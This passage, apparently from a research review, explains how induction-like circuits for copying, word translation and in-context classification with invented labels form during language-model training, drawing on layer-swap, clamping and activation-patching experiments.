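Copying "champ" is the mistake expected from a literal induction head, but to copy "irrtümlich" the model has to identify the word it is supposed to translate. The shift from the first error to the second, at around 7.5 billion tokens, was therefore progress even though both answers are wrong. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, the two kinds of copying together made up as much as 56.3% of the model's answers.

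The model may therefore have already been able to translate but copied instead. Körner and colleagues have some evidence against this, at least for the end of training. They used ExPLAIND to find the parameters that most promoted copying in Phase I. This method divides changes in the loss among the model's parameters and its training data. The parameters they found were the weights that determine what the attention heads in the lowest three layers pass on. Doubling these weights in the final model almost tripled copying, and halving them reduced the number of copied source words from 2,203 to 964.

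When copying became rarer, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, mostly on words for which copying gives the right answer. If copying had been hiding correct translations, accuracy should have risen. So in the final model, copying seems to be mainly what happens when translation fails, not the cause of the failure. This might have been different at 11 billion tokens, when copying was far more common.

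### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Körner and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints to see how far each part of the model had developed. They divided the 24 layers into a bottom block of ten, a middle block of six and a top block of eight. According to a common hypothesis, the lower layers of a multilingual model convert words into a representation shared across languages, the middle layers work on that representation, and the upper layers convert the result into the output language. The researchers took one or two blocks from the final checkpoint and the rest from an earlier one, then tested the hybrid without further training.

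| From the final checkpoint | From an earlier checkpoint | Translation by the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom and top | Middle | 90% of final accuracy with a middle block from 18.8 billion tokens, 98% with one from 25 billion |
| Bottom and middle | Top | About as good in the first half of training, slightly worse later |
| Middle | Bottom and top | No better than the earlier checkpoint |

By 18.8 billion tokens, halfway through training, the middle layers already supported almost 29% accuracy when they had mature layers on both sides. The intact model at that stage was less accurate. Körner and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms for translating words without shared tokens had largely formed before this was apparent in the model's answers.

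However, the hybrid outperformed the intact model at any checkpoint by at most about 30% of final accuracy, or ten percentage points. The intact model must therefore have reached at least 60% of its final accuracy by 18.8 billion tokens. It could already translate many words, although its middle layers had developed further than its accuracy showed.

Only the early rise of the curve is informative, because a hybrid that takes its middle block from the last checkpoint is the final model, so the curve must end at 100% of the final accuracy. Even the early rise may partly reflect the blocks becoming more compatible rather than a new mechanism forming, since an early middle block may not fit the final bottom layers.

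The other combinations suggest that the intact model was held back mainly by its bottom layers, which have to turn the tokens of a foreign word into a usable meaning. Every hybrid with the final checkpoint's bottom block translated better than the earlier checkpoint it came from, while adding only the final middle block did not improve translation. For much of training, a hybrid with an early top block did as well as one with an early middle block.

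The blocks also differed in their effect on copying. A hybrid with the final bottom and top blocks but a middle block from around the start of Phase II copied even more than the intact model. When the bottom and middle blocks were the final ones instead, the peak in copying disappeared. Learning not to copy therefore seems to require changes in both the middle and top blocks, although a hybrid could translate fairly well without all of those changes.

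### A separate mechanism or missing parts

The layer swaps support both ideas, but for different periods. Up to about 10 billion tokens, the model repeated words almost perfectly but could not translate words without shared tokens, and giving it mature outer layers brought no clear benefit. Its middle layers probably lacked something that copying did not require, which fits a separate mechanism that develops after copying. From about 19 billion tokens, the middle layers were nearly ready and further progress depended mainly on the layers around them, which fits the composition explanation.

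The task-demand explanation also remains possible. The bottom ten layers contain perceptrons as well as attention heads, and they may store much of what the model knows about the meanings of foreign words. Transplanting these layers from the final checkpoint into an early one may therefore supply missing vocabulary along with any missing circuit. Transplanting only the attention heads might help separate the two effects.

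It is also uncertain whether token induction heads produced the early copying in this model, and whether concept induction heads produced the later translation. Körner and colleagues did not calculate copying or prefix-matching scores for individual heads. In Llama-2-7B, the top concept head is in layer 14 of 32, counting from zero. The same relative depth in a 24-layer model would be layer 10 or 11, at the border between the bottom and middle blocks. If the smaller model's concept heads lie on both sides of that border, the layer swaps split them up.

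Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found a similar order in EuroLLM with a different method. Early checkpoints often copied words that they should have translated. But when the researchers averaged internal states from prompts in several other languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt, the model could often produce the correct translation. From early in training, this was at least as accurate as ordinary translation for most language pairs. The model therefore had a shared representation of meaning while it was still learning to use it.

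Two details limit this support. EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints cover 4 trillion tokens, so the typical gap between them is several times longer than the smaller model's entire training run, and the checkpoints can't show which came first within a gap. Some of the improvement also came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. The French word "tour" can mean "tower", but the unpatched model copied it into English, where "tour" is also a word. With the inserted state, the model wrote "tower". *When Meanings Meet* acknowledges that the patch had discouraged copying.

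A shared representation also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models on one or two languages, varying how the tokenizer divided its vocabulary between languages. A fairer division made the representations of translated sentences much more similar in the lower and middle layers, but it hardly changed how much training on one language helped the model predict text in the other. This is a reason to trust the layer swaps more than a similarity measure, because a hybrid has to produce the right word.

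Evidence from fully trained models makes a mechanism used only for translation less likely. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-8B translated sentences between many pairs of languages. Giving each language one score as a source and another as a target explained 93% of the variation, which leaves little for skills specific to a pair such as French and Turkish. A general translation mechanism that serves every pair would produce the same pattern, but Brinton and colleagues also found that many of the attention heads most important for translation affect grammatical choices within a single language.

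If translation relies on such general components, the model may learn to read and express meanings after it learns to copy, and may also form the connections that make this ability useful in a translation prompt. The layer swaps cannot show which of these developed last, because each swap replaced a whole block of six to ten layers at once, with 16 attention heads and a perceptron in every layer.

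## Which part forms last when small transformers learn to classify from examples

In a transformer with only two layers, a researcher can supply a single step of a circuit from the start of training and watch how quickly the other steps form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this for the induction circuit in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*

Their model saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two, and had to predict its label. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so A might be labelled 3 the next time and memorising labels didn't help. They used 50 characters and five labels. The model had eight attention heads in each layer and no perceptrons, and a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

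The model's loss first plateaued at 0.69, which corresponds to 50% accuracy. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the prompt, but not how to pick the right one. Then the loss dropped abruptly, and accuracy rose to 99.99% as heads in the second layer began to attend to the right label. The trained model also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had never seen. So even on this simple task, the model learned the two abilities at different times, and missing vocabulary can't explain the lag, because the labels have no meaning to learn.

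### Holding one part at its ideal output

Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into three parts. The previous-token head in the first layer carries out one part. The induction head carries out the other two: matching, which directs attention to the right label, and copying, which turns that label into the model's answer.

They then trained the model with one or more parts clamped, meaning that they replaced the part's output with the ideal output at every step of training. To clamp matching, for example, they made a second-layer head put all of its attention on the correct label. The model then had to learn only how to copy it. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the logits of those labels, so the model had to learn only where to attend. They kept one second-layer head active in these experiments, with the following results:

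| Clamped | Left to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| First-layer part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
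| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Falls almost smoothly |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Falls smoothly from the start |

The model learns any one of the three parts quickly if the other two already work. The plateau appears when at least two parts have to develop together, because each is of little use without the other.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows why. Suppose that training has to raise three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, until their product is 1. If the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

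$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

and changes the other two in the same way. When $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, $a$ grows at about a hundredth of the rate it would have if they were both 1. If all three numbers start at 0.1, they take 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5. With one number fixed at 1, the other two take 1.7 units, and with two fixed, the last takes 0.6. Nothing in this model switches on suddenly, yet the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops.

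Different parts can determine when the drop occurs. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters, the drop came later. With the other parts clamped, matching took longer to learn but copying did not, so matching caused the delay. Increasing the number of labels also delayed the drop, but in that case copying took longer to learn and matching did not. This makes sense, because a model has to match more precisely to tell more characters apart, and copy more precisely to produce more labels. The delays appeared for most of the five sets of initial weights they tried.

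This result makes the task-demand and composition explanations harder to separate. Adding labels makes the task more demanding, but it delays the ability by slowing the formation of one part of the circuit. Two tasks that need the same parts could therefore be learned at different times if one has more possible answers.

With matching clamped from the start of training, copying improved smoothly, but it seemed to form abruptly when Singh and colleagues tested saved checkpoints. They took the checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect attention to the right label, and measured the loss without further training. In that run, copying had developed alongside poor matching, which gave it little to learn from. The layer swaps in the translation model also tested checkpoints, so they indicate how far a block had developed in that run, but not how soon it could have developed if the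 other blocks had been ready.

The researchers clamped outputs because freezing trained weights gave inconsistent results. They took first layers from three trained networks, all with working previous-token heads, and froze each beneath a new second layer. The new network learned much faster when its frozen layer came from a network with the same initial weights. A first layer can output the right information in a form that another network's second layer isn't set up to use.

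The clamps also have side effects. The one for the first-layer part provides the previous token's identity separately from the current token's, which makes the second layer's task slightly easier than in a normal transformer. Learning became much slower when the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, apparently because some of those heads were needed for something else.

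Three of the eight first-layer heads were previous-token heads. In another test, Singh and colleagues removed the other five but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, and accuracy fell to 34%. The second layer still attended to the right places, but the information it copied from them was no longer adequate. The usual description of an induction circuit, with one previous-token head and one induction head, leaves out these five heads.

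### Redundant heads

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, although the task needs only one. The strongest head achieved about 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off. When the researchers switched off the strongest head instead, the other seven together also achieved about 98%. Switching off any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, even though some of them could do most of the task alone.

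Such compensation is a problem for the single-head ablations that Olsson and colleagues ran on their small models. Yin and Steinhardt ablated a large group of heads, which is less vulnerable to this problem but still misses any heads outside the group that compensate.

When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head, it learned the task whichever head they chose, but the loss dropped later than with all eight. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full model, but the rest of the order differed. The second head to form in the full model was one of the slowest alone, so when a head forms seems to depend partly on which others are already working.

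Even on this task, a model can succeed without an induction head. When the researchers clamped a head to attend only to the wrong label, the model quickly learned to gather both labels and subtract the wrong one.

### A task that literal copying cannot solve

Copying a label is enough for the task above because the queried character always appears among the examples. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut with a task that resembles few-shot translation. They created three sets of rules, each assigning one of 32 labels to each of 64 items. A prompt shows four items with their labels under one set, followed by a new item. The new item might have the label 5 under the first set, 9 under the second and 14 under the third, so the model has to work out from the four examples which set applies, then recall the right label.

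A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, followed by a perceptron, learned this in three phases:

| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New item attends to itself | New item attends to itself | The new item only | 30–40% |
| 2 | New item attends to the example labels | New item attends to itself | The new item and the labels | About 75% |
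| 3 | Each label attends to its own item | New item attends to the labels | The complete examples | 100% |

In the first phase, the model has memorised the three possible labels for each item but can't identify which one applies, so it is right about a third of the time. In the second phase, it uses the labels in the prompt without matching them to their items.

Minegishi and colleagues explain how this can help by using a simpler version with two sets of rules and $K$ items, each with its own label. Suppose that the new item's label is either 5 or 9. If 9 appears among the examples, it belongs to another item under the current rules, so the answer must be 5. The other candidate label appears among the four examples with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess, so its expected accuracy is

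$$\frac{4}{K-1}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

The predicted accuracy is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the second-phase attention patterns matched these predictions almost exactly. The second phase helps less as the number of items grows, and in the main task it disappeared with 128 or more items.

The plateaus in ordinary training were due to missing attention patterns, not to slow memorisation of the 192 item–label pairs, which the perceptron could learn without difficulty. When the researchers allowed a model to use only the third phase's attention patterns from the beginning, its accuracy rose to 100% in a single jump, as the composition explanation predicts when the late part is supplied early. A model restricted to the patterns of either earlier phase stayed at that phase's accuracy.

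The final circuit shares its first step with induction, since each label's position takes in information about the item before it. An induction head then retrieves a single label, while the final circuit combines information from several. The shared step suggests that a model trained to copy would already have half of the circuit for inferring a rule. Minegishi and colleagues didn't test this directly, for example by training a model to copy and then measuring how quickly it learned the harder task.

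The clear phases disappeared when each layer had two or more heads. In a model with two heads per layer, one head relied on the new item alone while the other developed the full circuit, and accuracy rose smoothly. This second head still went through something like the second phase at around 30,000 training steps, but the change was not visible in the accuracy curve. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models also rose gradually, and these results suggest that a smooth accuracy curve can hide abrupt changes in individual circuits.

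### One set of heads in two strategies

Two strategies can also share one part and compete for another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) again used sequences with two labelled characters and a query, but kept each character's label the same throughout training. There were 12,800 kinds of character, with 20 drawings of each. One of the two examples was always of the same kind as the query, so the model could either copy the label next to that example or remember the label from training and pick it out of the two in the prompt.

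To find out which strategy the model was using, the researchers swapped the labels. Suppose X had the label 24 during training and Y had 25. In the prompt X 25 Y 24 X, copying gives 25 and memory gives 24. The model relied on copying at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and after that the model used only memory.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this transition. Earlier checkpoints given the second layer from the end of training behaved almost exactly as before, except those from the very start. The first-layer heads, however, stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The second-layer heads still found a label and copied it to the output, but they now found it by its identity instead of by the character beside it.

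Yin and Steinhardt followed heads in the Pythia models whose prefix-matching scores started high and fell as their FV scores rose. These heads may have learned a new function, but a head's attention also depends on the output of earlier layers, so its prefix-matching score can fall even if its own weights stay the same. Swapping the head's weights between checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues (2025) did with the whole second layer, could distinguish these possibilities.

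The shared layer also made copying easier to learn. When the researchers randomised the labels so that only copying worked, a new model stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from the end of the earlier run and kept that layer fixed. That layer had been used for copying earlier in the run, so the researchers repeated the test with a layer from a model that could only ever use memory. This layer also helped a new model learn copying, but only if they took it from a point between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before then it had not developed enough, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised.

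A part from the final checkpoint is therefore not always the best one to transplant. If a part from late in training fails to produce an ability in an early model, the same part from the middle of training might still succeed.

### Context length and the order of formation

Clamping shows how the parts depend on each other, but not which one forms last when nobody intervenes. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) answered that question mathematically for a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The prompt contains $N$ items with labels, followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give its label. In simulations, only three quantities mattered for the induction head:

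- $\alpha$ controls how strongly each label attends to the item just before it.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the query attends to the label whose item matches.
- $\gamma$ controls how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved.

$\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all start at zero, and Muşat and colleagues count each as having emerged when it reaches ½. They proved that, for long enough contexts, $\gamma$ emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$ to emerge, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ take time proportional to $N^2$.

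The output comes first because it is useful even without trained attention. An untrained head averages everything in the prompt, and about one part in $2N$ of this average is the right label. Once the model outputs what it retrieves, retrieving the right label becomes useful. Matching can begin before the first layer has learned anything, because untrained attention already gives each label a trace of its own item. That trace is also proportional to $1/N$, so $\beta$ is learned at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Stronger attention to the previous item is useful only once matching has begun to use it, so $\alpha$ comes last.

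For large $N$ and small $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{N},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{\gamma e^{\alpha}}{2N^2},\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

Solving these gives the approximate training time at which each quantity reaches ½:

| Labelled items in the prompt | Output ($\gamma$) | Matching ($\beta$) | Attention to the previous item ($\alpha$) |
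|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2,450 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 69 | 9,700 | 17,200 |
| 200 | 139 | 38,600 | 68,700 |

Doubling the number of items doubles the time the output takes to form but quadruples the time for the complete head. The task with 100 items therefore lags far behind the task with 50, although both need the same three parts. However, each row describes a separate model. If one model trained on both tasks, the head it formed for the shorter prompts might also work on the longer ones, and the lag could be much smaller.

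The order of the last two parts depends on the threshold. With a threshold of ½, $\beta$ emerges first, because the third equation makes $\alpha$ about $\beta^2/2$, which reaches ½ only when $\beta$ is about 1. With a threshold above about 2, $\alpha$ would emerge first, because it overtakes $\beta$ when both are near 2. The head is also far from working when $\alpha$ is ½. With 50 items, the last label then gives its own item 1.7% of its attention, compared with 1.0% for each of the others. The dependence on $N^2$ is more robust, because the equations put the sudden completion of the head at about $2.5N^2$.

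Minegishi and colleagues found that a longer prompt had the opposite effect. With 16 or more examples, their model reached 100% accuracy quickly and in a single phase. The results differ because only one example in Muşat and colleagues' task contains the answer and the rest are distractions, whereas every example in Minegishi and colleagues' task is further evidence about which rules apply. So prompt length alone doesn't predict whether an ability will appear early or late.

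### What carries over to large models

The dependence between parts also appears in a language model. Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of a model trained on English into an otherwise random network, then trained the result. They measured how much of the trained model's advantage in perplexity each transplant preserved. The first layer alone preserved 14%, and six heads from the induction circuit (two previous-token heads and four induction heads) preserved 15%. Together they preserved 79%. The first layer with six trained heads chosen at random preserved only 37%, so the large gain did not come just from adding more trained heads. The experiment measured how well the model predicted ordinary text and did not test few-shot tasks.

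The order in which the parts form is less likely to carry over to large models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B, previous-token heads and induction heads both reached their milestones at the checkpoint near 6 billion tokens. The milestones for induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that attend to their own position came in a different order in each of three models with about a billion parameters. Each milestone requires a certain number of heads, such as 30 previous-token heads, so the milestones don't show when the first head of each kind formed. Large models also begin with small random weights, whereas Muşat and colleagues' proof assumes that every weight starts at zero.

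In Muşat and colleagues' small model, the number of updates grows quadratically with context length, so doubling the number of items quadruples it. In ordinary pretraining, longer texts reduce the number of updates. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For training texts of length $C$, the number of updates before induction heads form is proportional to $C^{-0.62}$, and the number of tokens to $C^{0.38}$. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of updates by about 35% and increases the number of tokens by about 30%. A likely reason for the difference is that a longer text gives a language model more predictions and repetitions to learn from, while the small model makes only one prediction per prompt.

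Minegishi and colleagues looked for their final circuit in GPT2-XL, a trained 48-layer model, using prompts with two labelled film reviews. In the early layers, the labels attended most to the words of their own reviews, and in the middle and later layers, the final position attended most to the labels. This matches the sequence in the small model, but it is only a pattern of average attention in a finished model. The researchers didn't intervene to test whether classification depended on it.

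Clamping is hard to apply to translation. For the small task, Singh and colleagues could write down the ideal output of each part, because the right label is always at a known position and copying means repeating it. Nobody can yet do this for a concept induction head or an FV head. A researcher would have to record that output from a trained model, and the experiments with frozen first layers suggest that another model might not be able to use it.

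## Classifying with invented labels in pretrained language models

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Andrew Gao and William Gao traced a similar task through language models trained on ordinary text. A typical prompt has lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and ends with "I would not go back to that place ->". The right answer is "bar", because the last sentence, like the first, is a complaint.

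This task requires less than translation because the model can take its answer from the prompt, which contains both labels, and needs no foreign vocabulary. But literal copying can't solve it, since the same arrow precedes both labels. The model has to recognise what kind of sentence it is labelling.

Invented labels also give the model less prior knowledge to rely on. When Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, nearly half of the models' preference for the right answer came from the meaning of the words rather than the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) had already used "foo" and "bar" as labels, and reported that the ability to learn such labels comes mainly with model size.

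### The circuit on one prompt

Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their fullest account is of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers (numbered from 0) with 32 heads each:

| Layers | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 16 duplicate-token heads | Attend from each label to earlier copies of it |
| 10–23 | About 20 writers | Write the class of each sentence into the label after it |
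| 20–23 | Pooling heads | Carry to the final arrow a signal that some label has repeated |
| 22–23 | 2 query heads | Write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow |
| 21–29 | About 90 readers | Attend to labels whose class matches, and copy them |
| 22–34 | 24 brakes | Push against the most recent label |
| 30–35 | Copiers | Turn what the readers collected into logits |

In the restaurant prompt, the writer heads attend from "bar" back to the words about the soup and the waiter, and add the class "complaint" to the vector at "bar". That vector now holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it, like an entry in a lookup table. The vector at "foo" holds the label "foo" and the class "compliment".

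At the final arrow, the query heads write the class of the new sentence. The reader heads match this class against the entries, attend more to those marked "complaint", and copy the label "bar" from them. Gao and Gao compare the query heads' output to that of FV heads, although it represents the class of one sentence rather than the task.

A reader's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when the prompt contains nothing worth reading. These heads put their unused attention on the first position of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose that a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ follow sentences of the same class as the new one. The reader's total attention to the matching labels is then

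$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r+e^{S}}$$

where $L$ is the score of a matching label, $S$ is the score of the first position, and $r$ is the contribution of all other positions. The non-matching labels have a score of zero. With invented values of $N=4$, $n=2$, $L=1$ and $r=2$, the matching labels get 18% of the attention if $S=3$ and 52% if $S=0$. Lowering the score of the first position is therefore enough to switch the reader on, even if the match itself gets no better.

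The signal that a label has repeated mainly shifts a reader's attention away from the first position, and Gao and Gao call it a gate. One strong reader put 91% of its attention on the first position when no label repeated, but only 21% when labels repeated. When Gao and Gao artificially added the signal to prompts without a repeated label, the first position's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels in the three readers they examined most closely.

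A gate is useful because most text contains no labelled examples, and a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. A repeated label is some evidence that the prompt follows a labelling system. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The gate's strength varies between models. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with a label on 10% of prompts and Llama-3.2-3B on 67%.

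When Gao and Gao fitted the formula to each head on prompts with 12 examples, it overestimated the attention of more than 90% of heads on prompts with 18. Each head seems to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are.

### Exchanging labels and exchanging sentences

To test this account, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and patched internal states from one into the other. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

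In one experiment, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer. In another, they left the labels alone and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that a label that had followed a compliment now followed a complaint. They then patched only the keys or only the values that the readers receive from the label positions. Keys determine where a head attends, and values are what it copies. These are the changes in the margin of Qwen3-4B, in nats:

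| Exchange | Whole effect | Through the values of eight readers | Through the keys of eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Exchanging labels changes what the readers copy, and exchanging a sentence changes where they attend. This double dissociation is good evidence that the label's vector holds two separate pieces of information. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin changed by only 0.08, so the readers respond to the class rather than the particular sentence.

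The eight readers account for only part of each effect. The values in all of layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the labels' effect. Patching the label positions in those layers accounted for −2.35 of the −2.87 nats of the sentence's effect. In their main text, Gao and Gao attribute the −2.35 nats to the keys, but their list of effects gives that figure for keys and values together. The results for the eight readers separate keys from values more cleanly.

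Patching both keys and values at the labels in every layer reproduces the whole effect of exchanging the labels in any transformer, so this result is not evidence of how a particular model classifies. The two prompts differ only at the labels, so the patch makes the rest of the network compute what it would have computed on the other prompt. Gao and Gao prove this, and their proof applies even to a network with random weights.

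A search for single important heads would have failed here, because removing the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The readers favour labels near the end of the prompt and the brakes counteract this, so without the brakes the model tends to choose the last label.

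Qwen3-4B needs many readers partly because each one is weak. No head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. But the readers are not interchangeable. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 and quadrupled the output of the remaining three. This recovered about half of what was lost when the labels were rare invented words, but very little when they were symbols such as "foo".

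The evidence for the gate is less complete. Ablating the 16 duplicate-token heads removed about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without a repeated label. The source of the other half is unknown. In SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same ablation moved the signal in the expected direction, but Gao and Gao consider the ablation's effect on the answer established only in Qwen3-4B.

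This kind of retrieval explains less when the labels are ordinary. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that models merge each sentence into its label and later retrieve labels by similarity. With four examples, Llama 3 8B classified 68.6% of sentences correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the labels lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while removing the examples lowered it by 17.9.

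When Cho and colleagues blocked the earlier step, in which the labels receive information about their sentences, performance fell by only 3.4 points. But they blocked attention only to the token just before each label. Gao and Gao's writer heads attend to the words of the sentence itself, so the information may still have reached the labels that way.

### What the class version of induction keeps

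Gao and Gao describe the readers as, in effect, induction heads that match on a class. The class version has the same two parts as the circuit Olsson and colleagues described, with the writers in place of the previous-token head and the readers in place of the induction head. The last step is still literal copying, since a reader that attends to "bar" promotes "bar".

The class version of the circuit matches classes instead of exact tokens. Many heads write information about a whole sentence at its label, and many heads read that information and match it with the class the model infers for the new sentence. The class version depends on earlier layers that can distinguish complaints from compliments, whereas the literal circuit can work on meaningless tokens. It also needs a signal to activate it.

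This resembles the third example head that Olsson and colleagues described, which attended to the labels of earlier lines of the same type. Their only evidence was the head's attention pattern and its direct effect on the logits, so Gao and Gao's interventions are much stronger evidence that a language model completes such patterns by matching and copying.

But the heads that do this need not be the ones researchers usually call induction heads. The prefix-matching test uses random tokens, which have no classes to match. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 heads with the highest induction scores worked against the readout. They kept the readers' attention on the first position, and ablating them raised the margin by about a nat. The retrieval in this task is a form of induction, but it would be wrong to credit it to the high-scoring heads.

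The dependence on class also suggests a reason for a lag. Some classes, such as whether a word has an even number of letters or what its third letter is, never became usable however many examples the prompt contained. Gao and Gao found that the model did not represent any of these classes in a linearly readable form at the final arrow. They then wrote a class into the matching labels and the final arrow by hand, using the direction in which the model normally represents the class of a sentence. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, but writing the class into only the labels or only the arrow had little effect.

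This intervention supplies a missing part, as the test for the composition explanation requires, but it does so in a fully trained model. The readers could use a class as soon as they received one. Early in training, a model might similarly have working readers but fail because its earlier layers can't yet recognise the class.

### Copying, withholding and retrieval in OLMo-2

Gao and Gao looked for the order in which the parts appear by testing six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, trained on 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and five of OLMo-2 7B, trained on 42 billion to 3.9 trillion. Every prompt had four examples. One set of prompts used two labels twice each, and the other used four labels once each. Each measurement used 30 prompts.

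They looked for three abilities. Copying means answering with a label when labels repeat. Withholding means not answering with a label when none repeats. Retrieval by class means preferring the right label to the wrong one when none repeats.

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at 21 billion tokens | Present at 42 billion tokens |
| Withholding | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present at 42 billion tokens |
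| Retrieval by class | Absent at every checkpoint | Present by 630 billion tokens |

At the first three checkpoints, the 1B model answered with a label on 63%, 73% and 60% of the prompts without a repeated label. At the last three, it did so on 13%, 3% and 17%. Even with 30 prompts, the fall from 60% to 13%, or from 18 prompts to 4, is too large to be sampling error.

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order of copying, withholding and retrieval, but neither the 1B nor the 7B model shows all three steps in turn. The 1B model shows withholding after copying but never retrieves by class. The 7B model shows both copying and withholding at its first checkpoint, and retrieval later. The full order therefore combines results from the two models and assumes that both develop in the same way. Gao and Gao also tested six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but it performed at chance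 on all of them, so it provides no evidence about the order.

The evidence for the last step is weak on its own. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model gave the right label an average margin of 0.86 nats and was right on 20 of 30 prompts (67%). Random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in 20. The margin was still 0.72 nats at 3.9 trillion tokens, which makes a fluke less likely.

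The test for retrieval is also strange. In one of the prompts without a repeated label, two sentences about food have the labels "foo" and "baz", two favourable reviews have "bar" and "vex", and the new sentence is about food. The test counts "foo" as right and "bar" as wrong, although "baz" would be an equally good answer. The prompt doesn't demonstrate one label per class, so it is reasonable not to answer.

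Gao and Gao therefore measure the third ability on prompts where the second ability suppresses the answer. Even the fully trained Qwen3-4B, which has working readers, had a margin of only 0.24 nats on these prompts. A model could fail this test even if it can retrieve by class when labels repeat.

The 1B model's margin was negative even at the first three checkpoints, when it still answered with a label on most of these prompts, so a closed gate can't explain its whole failure. Across all six checkpoints, the margin ranged from −3.5 to −0.5 nats. A model that merely ignored the class should have a margin near zero on balanced prompts, so these values may also reflect a bias towards particular labels or positions.

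Gao and Gao infer from the 1B model's poor answers that it never develops the readers and therefore never learns the task, but poor answers don't show that the parts are missing. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced a three-stage circuit for abstract rules in three model families and found that it was already working when accuracy was still low. Accuracy in that study rose with more examples in the prompt, not further training, but the result shows that a circuit can exist in a model that usually gets the answer wrong.

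Adding the gate signal to the 1B model's prompts would be a more direct test. In the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the margin on prompts without a repeated label by 1.75, 0.95 and 1.11 nats, respectively. If it had no effect in the 1B model, it would be more likely that the model lacks the readers or the class information they need.

Withholding may also work differently in the 1B model. When Gao and Gao ablated its duplicate-token heads at the end of training, theTR share of prompts without a repeated label that the model answered with a label rose from 17% to 73%. These heads help to open the readout in Qwen3-4B, but they seem to keep it closed in the 1B model. The 7B model behaved like the 1B model at early checkpoints and like Qwen3-4B once trained, so it changed how it withholds at some point after 42 billion tokens, although its answers already looked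 right by then.

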